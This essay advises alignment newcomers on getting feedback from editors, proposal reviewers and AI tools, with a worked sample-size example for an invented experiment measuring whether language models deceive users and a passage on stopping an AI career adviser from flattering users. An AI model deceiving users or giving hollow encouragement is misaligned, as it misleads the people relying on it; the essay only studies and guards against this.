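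A careful editor with no background in alignment can notice problems within the draft itself, such as a conclusion that goes beyond the experiment, a percentage without a total, or a term that changes meaning halfway through. But only someone who knows the subject will think to ask about a missing control experiment or a known fault in a dataset, because nothing in the text reveals them. The tutors in *We make the invisible visible* have the same limitation. They teach academic English to students from every department and are trained to recognise the student's expertise in the subject.

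An author looking for an expert can start by asking the editor for a name. Gertler used to forward drafts to people who knew the topic, and LessWrong's staff may still know someone, though the 2025 notice doesn't offer this. Some specialists volunteer. When Gertler announced his service, Saulius replied that he would comment on almost any post about animal welfare. An alignment researcher could make the same offer for one narrow subject.

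Without such an offer, Lena could email a researcher who works on probes and ask only, "Can we learn anything about a model's own lies from a probe trained on statements it reads?" The researcher might be able to answer in five minutes, and if the answer is "no", they wouldn't need to read the rest of the draft.

If the draft criticises someone's work, that person is often the best expert available to comment on it. The discussion of *Productive criticism*, an EA Forum post about showing drafts to the people they criticise, includes an email that one writer used when criticising a researcher's work. The writer promised to correct outright errors before publication. Counter-arguments that didn't convince the writer would probably appear in a reply box within the post, where the researcher could have the last word. The writer also offered to delay publication if the researcher wanted to comment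 but couldn't do so soon, for example within three weeks.

### A pool of authors who review each other

When LessWrong announced its feedback service in 2021, one commenter proposed a way to get more reviewers. Users would join or leave a pool by ticking a box in their settings, and software would match them to drafts by topic. Almost anyone could request basic feedback, including people with very little karma. An author might review two or three posts and get two or three reviews in return. The commenter had proofread a couple of thousand pages and was willing to help in quiet weeks, but probably wouldn't bother if they had to message someone each time they wanted to join or leave the pool. They also thought guaranteed feedback would make them more likely to start writing.

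With several reviewers, an author would still get something useful if one of them misunderstood the draft. The commenter hoped that, with volunteers' help, authors could get three reviews for every two they wrote. Justis edited 32 posts in his busy month of 2022. Three reviews for each would make 96, of which authors would write 64 and volunteers 32. At half an hour per review, volunteers would spend 16 hours a month, which seems manageable.

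In an exchange of reviews, expertise would be harder to get than reviewers' time. People who need reviews would have the strongest reason to join, and many of them would be newcomers. Three newcomers could tell Lena which parts of her draft confused them, but all three might miss the problem with her training data. Researchers who could spot it usually have colleagues to read their own drafts, so they would gain little from joining. Matching reviewers to drafts by topic wouldn't help much if the topics are as broad as "AI".

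The exchange also rewards people for finishing a review, whether or not it's any good. Someone who wants their own draft read can now paste a stranger's post into a chatbot and submit the result. Paid or professional reviewers don't fully solve the motivation problem either. The plan for *An alignment journal* describes the reviewing pool at one kind of existing venue as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". A pool could let authors rate the reviews they receive, and ask each reviewer only to summarise the main claim and mark the first place they got confused. A chatbot can imitate those answers too, but people have less reason to cheat when the task takes so little time.

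A first-time author may be reluctant to criticise two strangers' drafts before anyone has read their own. It would help if a review pool gave everyone their first review without asking for any in return. Until someone builds such a pool, authors can swap drafts with one or two people they met on a course.

### What users report and what studies have found

Most of the public comments from users are positive. One LessWrong author said Justis had pointed out several of their recurring mistakes, which would improve all their later writing. Another got exactly the feedback they wanted and realised how much else they wanted to change, but other things came up and they still hadn't published the draft. One of Gertler's users was glad he had pushed back on their ideas, because it helped uncover weak points in the argument. Another complained that he took too long to reply, and he agreed.

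These comments come from people who chose to reply to the editor or his announcement. Comparing edited posts with others would also be difficult, since most authors don't mention that Justis helped.

Universities have better data. *The Meaningful and Significant Impact of Writing Center Visits* (Salazar, 2021) combined 71 results from studies that compared a total of 8,168 students who visited a writing centre with 15,119 who didn't. The average effect was 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average visitor did better than about 68% of non-visitors. The effect was larger for struggling writers, at 0.65. But in many studies of this kind, students choose whether to visit, and those who do may be more motivated.

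Evidence on a single consultation is harder to find. *By Turns Pleased and Confounded* (Pleasant, Niiler and Jagannathan, 2016) compared first-year students who had to discuss a draft with a tutor to students who had no consultation. According to *We make the invisible visible*, the students without a consultation improved their papers significantly more between draft and final version, but those who saw a tutor wrote much better papers both before and after the meeting. One suggested explanation is that they worked harder on the draft because they knew someone would discuss it with them, which left less to improve. If so, much of the benefit came before the meeting. The two groups may also have differed from the start.

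Elon University's *Bleakney publishes study on impact of writing center consulting* describes interviews and recorded sessions which suggest that students act on the advice they get. Students revised in direct response to the conversation, and some applied advice about one section to parts of the paper they hadn't discussed. This supports the LessWrong author who expected to write better in future, but the study had no comparison group.

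An experiment at a university in the Gulf tested whether such gains last. Two teachers randomly chose which classes would take eight practice essays to a writing tutor during one semester and which would take the same course without tutoring. At the end, every student wrote a new essay under test conditions. The 35 tutored students in the analysis had gained 5.54 marks out of 20 since the start, and the 30 untutored students had gained 4.12. Nearly all the difference came from marks for answering the question and organising the essay, while both groups improved about equally in grammar and vocabulary. The tutors had been told to deal with content and organisation first and had only 25 minutes, so they may rarely have reached grammar.

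The analysis left out more than half of the tutored group, including anyone who missed a session, so the remaining students may have been unusually diligent. The two teachers also marked the essays and knew which classes had tutoring. Even if the whole difference is real, it took eight sessions to produce, and a newcomer who sends one post to a forum editor gets feedback only once.

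## Reviewing a research proposal

Lena found out only after her experiment that 100 dialogues were too few to tell a score of 58 from guessing. If she had shown someone her plan first, she could have collected more. A proposal reviewer reads a page or two about a project before it starts, when a mistake like this is still easy to fix, and helps the newcomer decide whether to do the project at all.

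### Six questions and a verdict

It makes sense to ask the questions in this order because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary. For example, if someone has already published the experiment, the reviewer doesn't need to estimate how many hours it would take.

| Question | A good answer contains | Likely verdict without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the claim? | One sentence that could turn out to be false | Change |
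| 2. Which risk or research question does it bear on? | A named problem, and how the result would help with it | Change or drop |
| 3. What have other people already done? | The two or three closest studies, and how this one differs | Drop, or change to a deliberate replication |
| 4. What result would change anyone's mind? | The result, and who would act differently after seeing it | Change |
| 5. What is the cheapest test? | A trial of a day or two that could sink the idea | Shrink |
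| 6. Can this person do it in the time? | Hours for each task, and the skills and computing power they already have | Shrink |

If all six answers are good, the verdict is to proceed. Shrinking a project means doing less work on the same question, while changing it means altering the question or the method. The reviewer should choose a verdict even when unsure, and say what would reverse it. Otherwise, a newcomer can get a dozen comments and still have to guess whether the reviewer thinks the project is worth doing.

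### Fifty prompts or 290

In this invented example, Ines is a software developer who has ten hours a week for eight weeks. She suspects that Model B deceives people more often than Model A, which comes from a different company. She plans to write 50 prompts, give them to both models and count the deceptive answers. She expects 20% of A's answers and 30% of B's to be deceptive.

The reviewer first asks what counts as deceptive, since a model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one. Ines decides to put the truth in the prompt. In one scenario, the model plays a car dealer who knows the brakes are faulty, and its answer counts as deceptive if it tells the buyer they're fine.

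She wants to know whether training a model to follow instructions makes it more willing to deceive people on a user's behalf. But A and B differ in so many ways that she couldn't attribute a gap between them to that training. The reviewer suggests comparing two versions of one open model, from before and after the training. The reviewer also knows of a public collection of 400 similar scenarios that nobody has used for this purpose.

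The next problem is the number of prompts. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximate formula for the number needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% significance level. If the two versions are equally deceptive, Ines will wrongly conclude that they differ about 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that she has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rates are the ones she expects. With 20% and 30%, the formula gives

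n = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 290

Ines therefore needs about 290 prompts per model. With 50, her chance of detecting the difference is only about 21%. If she gets the result she expects, 10 deceptive answers from one version and 15 from the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points, so she can't say which version is more deceptive. If one version gives 10 deceptive answers, the other has to give 19 for a significant result, a gap nearly twice the one she expects.

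The answer depends heavily on Ines's guess about the gap. If the true rates are 20% and 25%, she needs nearly 1,100 prompts per model. But the formula assumes that the two sets of answers are independent, and she will give both versions the same scenarios, so she can instead compare them scenario by scenario with McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the versions behave differently. If the newer version alone deceives in 15% of scenarios and the older one alone in 5%, about 155 scenarios are enough. Rewording ten scenarios 29 times each would also make 290 prompts, but she would learn much less from them than from 290 different scenarios.

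Before any of this, she can try 20 scenarios in an evening and ask a friend to label the answers separately. A version that deceives 20% of the time has only about a 1% chance of showing no deception in 20 scenarios, so finding none in either version would be a good reason to stop.

Time is the last question. Writing 290 scenarios at 15 minutes each would take about 73 of her 80 hours. With the public collection, her main task is to label 580 answers, which takes about ten hours at a minute each. The reviewer writes:

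> Change it, then go ahead. Compare the two versions of the open model instead of A and B, and use the public scenarios. Try 20 this week. If you and your friend agree on the labels and at least one version sometimes deceives, run 290. If neither does, drop it. I haven't checked whether the scenarios were in the model's training data, so please look into that.

A reviewer can spot the problem with the 50 prompts by reading one page for about ten minutes. Without the review, Ines would probably have spent three weeks of evenings on the experiment and had nothing to report.

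### Where to find a reviewer

FAR AI's mentoring scheme can match a newcomer with an expert for a single in-depth session, which is the right length for reviewing a proposal. FAR AI looks for mentors with at least five years' experience in software engineering, research or business. A staff member talks to each mentor about their skills, then contacts them when there is a suitable mentee. An experienced engineer can probably judge whether Ines has enough time, but may not know whether anyone has already done her experiment. FAR AI's page about the scheme is undated and written for mentors, so newcomers would need to ask whether it still makes matches.

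On LessWrong, Carson Jones offered free "debugging-style" conversations to alignment researchers who wanted to become more effective. He had spent four years in operations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, and said he wasn't a researcher and would mostly ask questions. That could help someone who can't yet state their claim, but it won't replace having someone check the design. The offer dates from 2024 or earlier, and he may no longer have time.

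Training programmes comment on proposals because they need good projects. AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which teams work on a project for three months, tells applicants in its proposal template that they can submit an unfinished plan and get help with it if they apply in time. In one earlier round, the organiser whose ideas best matched a proposal worked on it with the applicant, and the camp also asked past project leads and a few trusted people for comments. For the edition that ran from January to April 2026, it promised some planning help to the project leads it accepted, and wanted applicants with some research experience. Newcomers should check what help their round offers before relying on it for feedback.

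Funders usually keep detailed help for the strongest applicants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their theory of change, plan and budget before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Anyone can still use the first-stage criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. According to AISI's undated page *Our priority research areas*, applications were closed and AISI expected to reopen them in summer 2026, so anyone interested may want to check whether it has. Coefficient Giving closed its roughly $40 million call for technical safety proposals in April 2025.

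Outside these rounds, the easiest place to start is still LessWrong's feedback on ideas for posts.

### Evidence from medical research

Medical researchers have had services like this for years, and some services have published results. At the University of California, Davis, two statisticians hold office hours for two hours a week, divided into six 20-minute appointments. *4183 Micro-consults* (Taylor and Stewart, 2020) reports that this format replaced an informal one-hour drop-in in 2014, and that the average number of consultations rose from about 91 to about 150 a year. Only 29% of consultations were about sample size or study design, while 57% were about analysing and interpreting data. Many of the researchers who asked about analysis had presumably collected their data already, so it was too late for the advice Ines got.

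People who use such services nearly always like them. *Developing a biostatistical support system in a resource-restricted academic institution in Africa* reports that all 166 people who rated walk-in statistics consultations at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg called the help good, very good or excellent. When no rating falls below "good", a service can't use the ratings to find its bad sessions.

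*Advancing translational science through biostatistics, epidemiology, and research design consultations* (Rajgopal, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed both researchers and consultants after 62 free consultations in the US state of Georgia. Of the 26 researchers who replied, 69% were extremely satisfied and 19% somewhat satisfied. The consultants were less happy with the sessions. Some researchers arrived without clear goals or enough information, and the consultants reported that 65% of the projects needed more than one session. Nobody followed up to see whether the research improved.

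The University of California, Los Angeles, runs sessions that are closer to a proposal review. Four to six weeks before a grant deadline, two or three senior researchers and a moderator meet the applicant for an hour. The reviewers have had the draft for up to a week and have already written comments and scores. The applicant listens silently for the first half, then responds. In the last five minutes, the reviewers recommend either submitting as planned or waiting. The moderator usually spends another 20 to 30 minutes helping the applicant decide which criticisms matter most.

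*A CTSA-based consultation service to advance research on special and underserved populations* (Vizueta, Sarkisian and Szilagyi, 2020) reports on 42 of these meetings. About 23% of applicants postponed their submission. Funders had approved eight of the 14 career development grant applications they had decided on, and four of 14 research grant applications. The study had no comparison group, and there were so few decisions that a couple of different outcomes would change the success rates a lot.

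England's health research funder, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), has paid for study design advice across the country. *Building research capital to facilitate research* (2013), by Green and Rein, who ran one of the ten regional centres, describes a hospital consultant who got in touch two weeks before a deadline, when there was time only for general advice. After his outline got through, an adviser helped him redesign the study and found him a statistician and a health economist. Advisers often don't learn what happened to the applications they helped with. One writes on a University of Brighton blog that the service would be much easier to evaluate if funders told them.

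Some evidence supports advice to involve a statistician and run a pilot. *Features of successful bids for funding of applied health research* (Turner, Davidson and colleagues, 2014) examined 296 outline proposals to an NIHR programme that had already chosen the research questions. In the main analysis, 81% of shortlisted proposals named a statistician, compared with 54% of the rest. Proposals that reported a completed pilot were also more likely to succeed, but there were only ten of them. Strong teams may be more likely to do both, so neither finding shows that adding a statistician or a pilot would rescue a weak proposal.

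The best experiment, *Grant writing coaching groups* (Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues, 2026), tested much more than a single session. In it, 367 early-career medical researchers in the United States got eight group coaching sessions over five months. The researchers running the study randomly assigned the 76 groups to different versions of the programme. In half the groups, each participant's scientific mentor had to review an early page of the proposal for the coach, attend a group session and meet the coach and participant midway to compare feedback. In the other half, the mentor and coach had no contact. Half the groups also got up to ten hours of individual coaching afterwards.

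Among university faculty, 42% of those whose mentors took part in the coaching won a national grant, compared with 28% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of winning were 1.87 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.27). Among postdoctoral researchers, who are probably more like alignment newcomers, the figures were 23% and 21%. The extra hours of coaching made no clear difference after adjustment.

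Everyone in the trial had coaching, so the trial can't show whether coaching works. Faculty did much better than the national average, but the researchers had selected people who already had preliminary data and time to write. The result for mentors is still a reason to put a general reviewer in touch with someone who knows the subject before paying for more of the reviewer's time. Ines might get more from one conversation between a statistician and a deception researcher than from a separate call with each.

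### How a review can mislead

A reviewer who has only skimmed the plan may criticise something the newcomer didn't propose. One of the researchers in Georgia complained that the consultant "did not understand our project" and so couldn't answer questions about it. The reviewer can start by restating the claim in their own words and letting the newcomer correct it, which takes a minute. A quick review is better at finding faults visible in the plan, such as using 50 prompts when 290 are needed, than flaws in a dataset the plan only names. An automated reviewer given only the plan can't find those flaws either.

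Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so a reviewer who thinks tests of deception are a waste of time may tell Ines to drop hers whatever its design. She should ask whether the reviewer thinks the experiment can't answer her question or just wouldn't ask that question. A flaw in the experiment is a good reason to change the plan, but if the reviewer just wouldn't ask the question, she should get another opinion, preferably from someone who works on deception. At the Los Angeles meetings, the second reviewer concentrates on points where they disagree with the first, so applicants hear which criticisms are a matter of judgement.

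Some newcomers hesitate to send a plan because they fear someone will steal it, though for most first projects the greater risk is probably that nobody points out its flaws. Advisers in the NIHR's current service keep what they read confidential, according to the University of Leicester's *NIHR Research Support Service Hub*. AI Safety Camp recommends a link that lets its organisers share the draft with trusted advisers, but applicants can restrict access to three named people. A newcomer writing to an individual can ask them not to pass the plan on, and can describe the question before sending the full design. A reviewer who is already working on the same idea should say so before reading further, or the newcomer may later suspect theft.

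Encouragement can also sound like a promise of money. Cardiff University's *RDCS supports wide range of researchers to successfully submit proposals* describes a design service whose involvement ends when a team submits its application. Any later partnership with the university's trials unit is a separate arrangement. *Establishing a Canadian national clinical trials network for kidney disease* describes a committee that gives every investigator written feedback but writes a letter of support only if asked, and only for a trial it considers feasible, sound and important. An alignment reviewer can make the same distinction by saying "I think you should run this, but I have no say in who gets a grant." Even help from a funder doesn't guarantee a grant. AISI worked on proposals with 101 shortlisted applicants and funded 60 projects, so Ines shouldn't give up her salary just because a reviewer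 told her to proceed.

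## Deciding what to give to an AI adviser or reviewer

Ines could have shown her plan for 50 prompts to a chatbot before asking a person. A current model should be able to work out within a minute that she needs about 290. But she couldn't have learned from the chatbot that another group had started the same experiment without announcing it, and she might not have known which of the chatbot's other criticisms to believe.

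### The tools on offer

80,000 Hours launched a beta version of AdvisorBot, an AI adviser, in late 2025 to help people prepare for calls, explore jobs and get career advice. By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* listed a chat with the AI adviser as step 1 and an application to speak to a person as step 2. Signing up takes about a minute. 80,000 Hours warns that the adviser is experimental and that administrators may read conversations, so users should leave out anything they wouldn't want staff to see.

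The adviser runs on Claude Fable, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. Addison and colleagues don't fine-tune it (train it further) on career advice, because Anthropic doesn't allow this for Fable and the team thinks the best existing models give better advice than the open ones they could fine-tune. They also haven't built a system to look up relevant articles and add them to each prompt. The model can already draw on much of 80,000 Hours' material because it was in the training data, and the team instructs it to search when details matter or may have changed. The sign-up page describes the adviser as "trained on our research", which could easily mislead users into thinking the team fine-tuned it.

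The team has added guidelines for career conversations, a search of the job board, a quiz, a memory of what users have said, and emails about deadlines to the adviser. It has also worked to stop the adviser from telling everyone they're a great fit. In one test, the team presents it with cases of "the rationally pessimistic user", who correctly suspects that a job is too much of a stretch for now, and checks that it doesn't offer meaningless encouragement.

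An adviser that discouraged everyone would also pass this test, so the test needs a counterpart with users who underrate themselves, as some people who never applied for advising did. Addison doesn't describe such a counterpart.

Addison warns that the adviser's confidence sometimes doesn't match the evidence, and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. Users rate it 6.0 out of 7 on average, from 911 ratings, almost exactly what people gave their calls with human advisers in 2024. But the site asks for a rating after the adviser's fourth message, before anyone has had time to act on the advice.

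The AI Safety Careers Navigator suggests next steps to newcomers who upload a CV and answer a few questions. It also explains why the steps fit and answers follow-up questions. Its creator, who had never written code before, built it with an AI coding tool and asked users to report bad advice. It's fine as a source of ideas, but its advice isn't a good enough reason to turn down a job.

RoastMyPost runs separate checks on a draft's facts, spelling, logic, forecasts, arithmetic and links. Its developer said that the rate of false alarms was significant and recommended using the tool to flag problems for a person to check. One author found that it had marked a post's main thesis as false, citing the arguments the post was arguing against, but that it was useful for finding confusing phrases. These complaints may be out of date, because nearly all the checks used Claude Sonnet 4.5 at launch.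 Newer models have since overtaken it, and the developer planned to switch to better models as they came out.

### What people can still add

An AI adviser can start at midnight and talk for three hours with everyone who asks, so a service doesn't have to ration it. It can also search every vacancy on the job board, including obscure ones a human adviser has never noticed.

An AI adviser can't vouch for anyone. When a human adviser recommends someone to a hiring manager, the manager pays attention partly because the adviser's reputation will suffer if the candidate is unsuitable. People in the field also know unpublished things, such as which team is about to lose its funding or which supervisor never reads drafts. And a newcomer who gets bad advice from a person can go back and ask them to explain it, which may make the adviser more careful.

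The AI adviser helps with introductions indirectly, because users can choose to add what they tell it to a database that 80,000 Hours' headhunters search on behalf of employers, including for jobs that aren't public. But people still do the important part of these searches. In its update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours said it was shifting effort from fully automated searches to searches by people using AI, because a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones.

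Not every human adviser has contacts or private knowledge. A newcomer gives up much less by choosing the AI adviser over a volunteer who entered the field last year than by choosing it over a senior researcher.

### Does Justis's warning still hold?

In his 2025 notice about LessWrong's feedback service, Justis wrote that LLMs were "pretty bad at catching subtler inconsistencies". He added that their rewording often changed an author's meaning and almost always pulled the prose towards their own style. He admitted that, as a paid editor, he would naturally think human editors were better. He also runs his own blog posts past several LLMs, and he advised authors to try both LLMs and human editors.

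The first complaint looks weaker now, at least for mathematics. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Google's models on 26 papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors when it read each paper once. Google's tool found 26. It divides a paper into parts, spends more computing time on the hard ones and then checks the combined report. The errors were already public, so some may have been in the training data, and the researchers didn't count false alarms. Finding a faulty proof is also different from noticing that a forum post uses "deception" in two senses.

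The complaint about rewording has held up better. In 2026, LessWrong's moderators also warned in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that LLM edits often add qualifiers or swap words in ways that change what a sentence claims, and that authors can miss this because their attention slips when they read typical LLM prose. If Lena's chatbot changed "may not work on dialogue" to "does not work on dialogue", the sentence would read more smoothly, but her evidence would no longer support it. She can avoid this by asking for comments and making the changes herself.

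### Controlled studies of AI feedback

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). For about half of the papers, the researchers emailed the authors a link to LLM feedback. Over the next month, these authors posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 among those who were not emailed. That is an increase of about 13%, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many authors may never have opened the feedback.

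The increase was about 19% among authors early in their careers and 20% among those based only outside English-speaking countries. Among more established authors, it was too small to distinguish from zero. This is encouraging for newcomers, who resemble the authors who responded. But the email may have worked partly as a reminder, and a revised paper isn't necessarily a better one. The feedback dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

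In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while people raised almost nine on average, so some of the gap may come from people including minor remarks.

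The AI reviewers were weakest on the methods of particular subfields, on keeping track of long papers with many files, and on telling minor problems from major ones. Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of people. If a newcomer gets the same answer from three chatbots, that is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than if three researchers had agreed.

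AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one labelled AI review as well as reviews from people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt more on minor issues. Of the reviewers and committee members who answered, 49% said the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught. Respondents had volunteered and knew which reviews came from the AI.

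Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted to ICML, another large machine learning conference. Of the 733 who answered a survey, 91% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, and 31% ran new experiments because of it. But only 65% said it was mostly or entirely factual. One common failure was telling authors that a correct argument was wrong. An experienced author can usually dismiss a mistaken comment and keep the rest, but a newcomer may spend a week fixing something that was already right. A human reviewer with 15 minutes can help by going through the AI's list and crossing out whatever doesn't matter.

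There is less evidence about research plans. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) compared LLM comments with expert reviews on only two proposals. It suggests that experts may list only the faults serious enough to get a proposal rejected, so an LLM's smaller points could still help an applicant improve it.

AI can also comment on a human reviewer's work. In a randomised study, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), an LLM system gave reviewers at the machine learning conference ICLR feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), the system looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. About 27% of reviewers who got feedback changed their reviews, and the changes made the reviews longer and more informative.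 A volunteer adviser could ask an AI to check a follow-up email for the same three problems before sending it.

Some services may prefer to ban reviewers from using LLMs. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers either to a complete ban or to a policy that allowed LLMs for understanding papers and polishing text. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to using one in a way it prohibited. Because many reviewers broke the rules, the trial measured the effect of the policies more than the effect of LLM use. A newcomer who doesn't want an unpublished plan pasted into a chatbot should ask the reviewer directly, whatever the service's rules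 are.

### More drafts for the same readers

AI tools make it easier to review work, but also to produce work that needs reviewing. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Jayaram and colleagues think the evidence that AI caused the growth at such conferences is compelling, though they can't prove it. A forum editor needs at least ten minutes to read a 3,000-word post that a chatbot wrote in one minute, and much longer to check an experiment it reports, which may never have been run.

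LessWrong has made its rules on AI text increasingly strict. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* reported a growing number of posts that seemed to be LLM-written, and barred first-time writers from including any AI text. Under the 2026 policy, a new user whose post consists mostly of labelled LLM blocks is still unlikely to get it approved. Software now rejects unlabelled posts from both new and approved users if they score too high on an LLM detector, and the moderators planned to lower the maximum allowed score.

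The moderators mainly argue that readers want to know what the author believes. If someone asks why an author is so confident about a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a bad answer. Editors have a similar problem. Justis can ask whether an author meant A or B, but the question is useless if the author had neither in mind.

Some authors think this is too strict. Neel Nanda dictates a rough draft, has an LLM turn it into prose and then edits the result. He worried that the policy would force him to label several widely read posts as LLM output. The moderators told him the posts were fine, and that other authors could ask for a check before publishing. These checks are fair to careful authors but give the staff more drafts to read. In the same discussion, one moderator agreed with Justis's argument that the vast majority of people who think they can use LLMs well for writing are mistaken.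 Established users also misjudge their LLM-assisted posts, though less often than new users, so high karma doesn't guarantee good judgment.

AI-text detectors also make mistakes. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study of 50,156 reviews in which detectors often labelled human-written text as LLM-written when an LLM had only polished it. Detectors may also be less accurate for people writing in a second language, who seem to benefit most from AI feedback. Before rejecting a borderline draft, an editor could ask the author to explain the main claim in a two-minute call, which someone who did the experiment can do even in imperfect English.

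### Who should do what

The table is for a newcomer who can use an AI tool now and might get one short session with a person later.

| Task | Give to AI | Keep for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding courses, jobs and deadlines | The search, with links to check | Openings that aren't public |
| Preparing for an advising call | Questions about options and constraints | The decision that is still unclear |
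| Judging fit for a role | A comparison of the CV with the advert | A second opinion from someone who hires for it |
| Improving a draft | Typos, unclear sentences and possible errors, as comments | Whether the claim is new and worth making |
| Checking a research plan | Calculations and a search for similar work | Which faults matter, and whether to go ahead |
| Getting an introduction | A first draft of the request | The introduction |

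AI could also help decide who gets a session with a human adviser. A commenter on Addison's announcement suggested making the AI adviser the "allocation layer" for human advisers. Unlike a short application form, the AI adviser may have several weeks of information about what someone has tried and where they got stuck. One reply said the idea was basically right but had complications.

Users may be less honest if they know that the conversation affects their chances of getting a call. For example, they may be less willing to admit that they're thinking of giving up on research, which an adviser needs to know. The AI could instead write a short summary when the user applies for a call, and send it only after the user has corrected it. People who don't want to talk to a chatbot should still be able to use the ordinary form.

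The summary should include what the AI couldn't help with. If Priya has already compared her degree with the jobs and only needs to ask a hiring manager whether she'd get an interview without it, an adviser who knows one can see that a call is worthwhile. If she hasn't looked at any job adverts, the AI can help her do that tonight.

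## Measuring what one session changes

Suppose Priya starts a job in AI governance four months after her call. She was already considering such jobs and might have got one anyway, so her adviser can't be sure the call helped. To find out what calls achieve, a service has to know what happened to similar people who asked for a call and didn't get one. Jen had no such comparison group for her LinkedIn pilot, and most services don't have one either.

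### A randomised trial of one-hour calls

The most direct evidence comes from another field. Animal Advocacy Careers, founded in 2019 to bring talented people into animal charities, gave calls of about an hour, similar in style to those at 80,000 Hours. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* (2021) describes a trial in which the charity randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants to invite to a call, and 62 of them had one. The other 66, the control group, got an email apologising that the service wasn't available to them. The charity had publicly registered its study plan in advance.

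Six months after people applied, the charity asked both groups about their attitudes, their career plans, the career steps they had taken, and how much good they now expected to do. The invited group scored 1.05 points higher on average for career-related behaviours, a measure that combines several actions. The share of people who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the invited group than in the control group. The differences were similar for the shares who said they had substantially changed how much they gave or volunteered, had several in-depth conversations about their career, or joined a directory of advocates. The share who said they had changed which charities they supported was about 20 percentage points higher.

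The new roles matter most here, because joining a directory takes a few minutes and the call itself could count as one of the in-depth conversations.

Invited people also rated their expected impact 0.48 points higher. According to Animal Advocacy Careers, this is equivalent to a quarter of them moving up one step on the scale, for example from "no change or very similar impact" to "somewhat higher impact". Their career plans did not differ significantly, and there was no sign of an effect on attitudes. The charity had predicted better results, but still found these impressive if the calls had caused them.

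As a further check, staff looked up applicants on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied and compared their roles with their earlier ones. The charity called the results promising, but warned that judging the roles was subjective and that most people probably need longer to act on a new plan. Unlike the survey, this check could cover people who hadn't responded, and it gave nobody a chance to exaggerate their progress to please an adviser.

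The charity tested its online course in a second trial at about the same time.

| | One-hour call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 | 120 did at least a tenth of it, and 42 finished |
| Time for each participant | About 1 hour | About 10 hours |
| Staff time, including setting up | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Staff time for one more participant | About 2 hours | Almost none |
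| Difference in career plans | Similar to the course, but not significant | 0.67 points |

For the course, 0.67 points mostly meant that about two in ten more people had made small changes to their long-term plans, and between one and two in ten more had made small changes to the job they would apply for next. Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that a call helped each person slightly more, but that the course was slightly better value because it took less than a third of the staff time per applicant. In a rough model, a scaled-up course was about twice as cost-effective as scaled-up calls, but the figure was so uncertain that the charity gave it little weight.

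Neither trial randomly assigned people between a call and the course, though. People who applied for calls tended to know more about effective altruism already, so the two trials measured effects on different kinds of people. One commenter thought the charity had analysed the comparison in more depth than the evidence could support.

### Why the trial settles little

More people dropped out of the control group than the invited group before the second survey. The same commenter, who had discussed the study with the charity, recalled that those who remained in the two groups also differed in ways a call couldn't have caused. This suggests that people didn't drop out at random.

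Uneven drop-out can make a useless call look effective. Suppose half of 200 applicants get a call that changes nothing, and 20 people in each group find a new role within six months. In the call group, people with new jobs are pleased to tell their adviser, so 18 of the 20 answer the survey, along with 54 of the other 80. In the control group, people with new jobs have little reason to help a charity that turned them down, so only 9 of the 20 answer, along with 51 of the other 80. The survey would then show new roles for 25% of respondents who had a call and 15% of those who didn't, though the true rate is 20% in both groups.

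| | Invited | Control |
|---|---|---|
| New roles in the whole group | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People who answered | 72 | 60 |
| New roles among those who answered | 18 (25%) | 9 (15%) |

The survey shows an additional one in ten people with a new role, which is about what Animal Advocacy Careers found. Drop-out can also hide a real benefit if the people a call helped most are too busy to reply.

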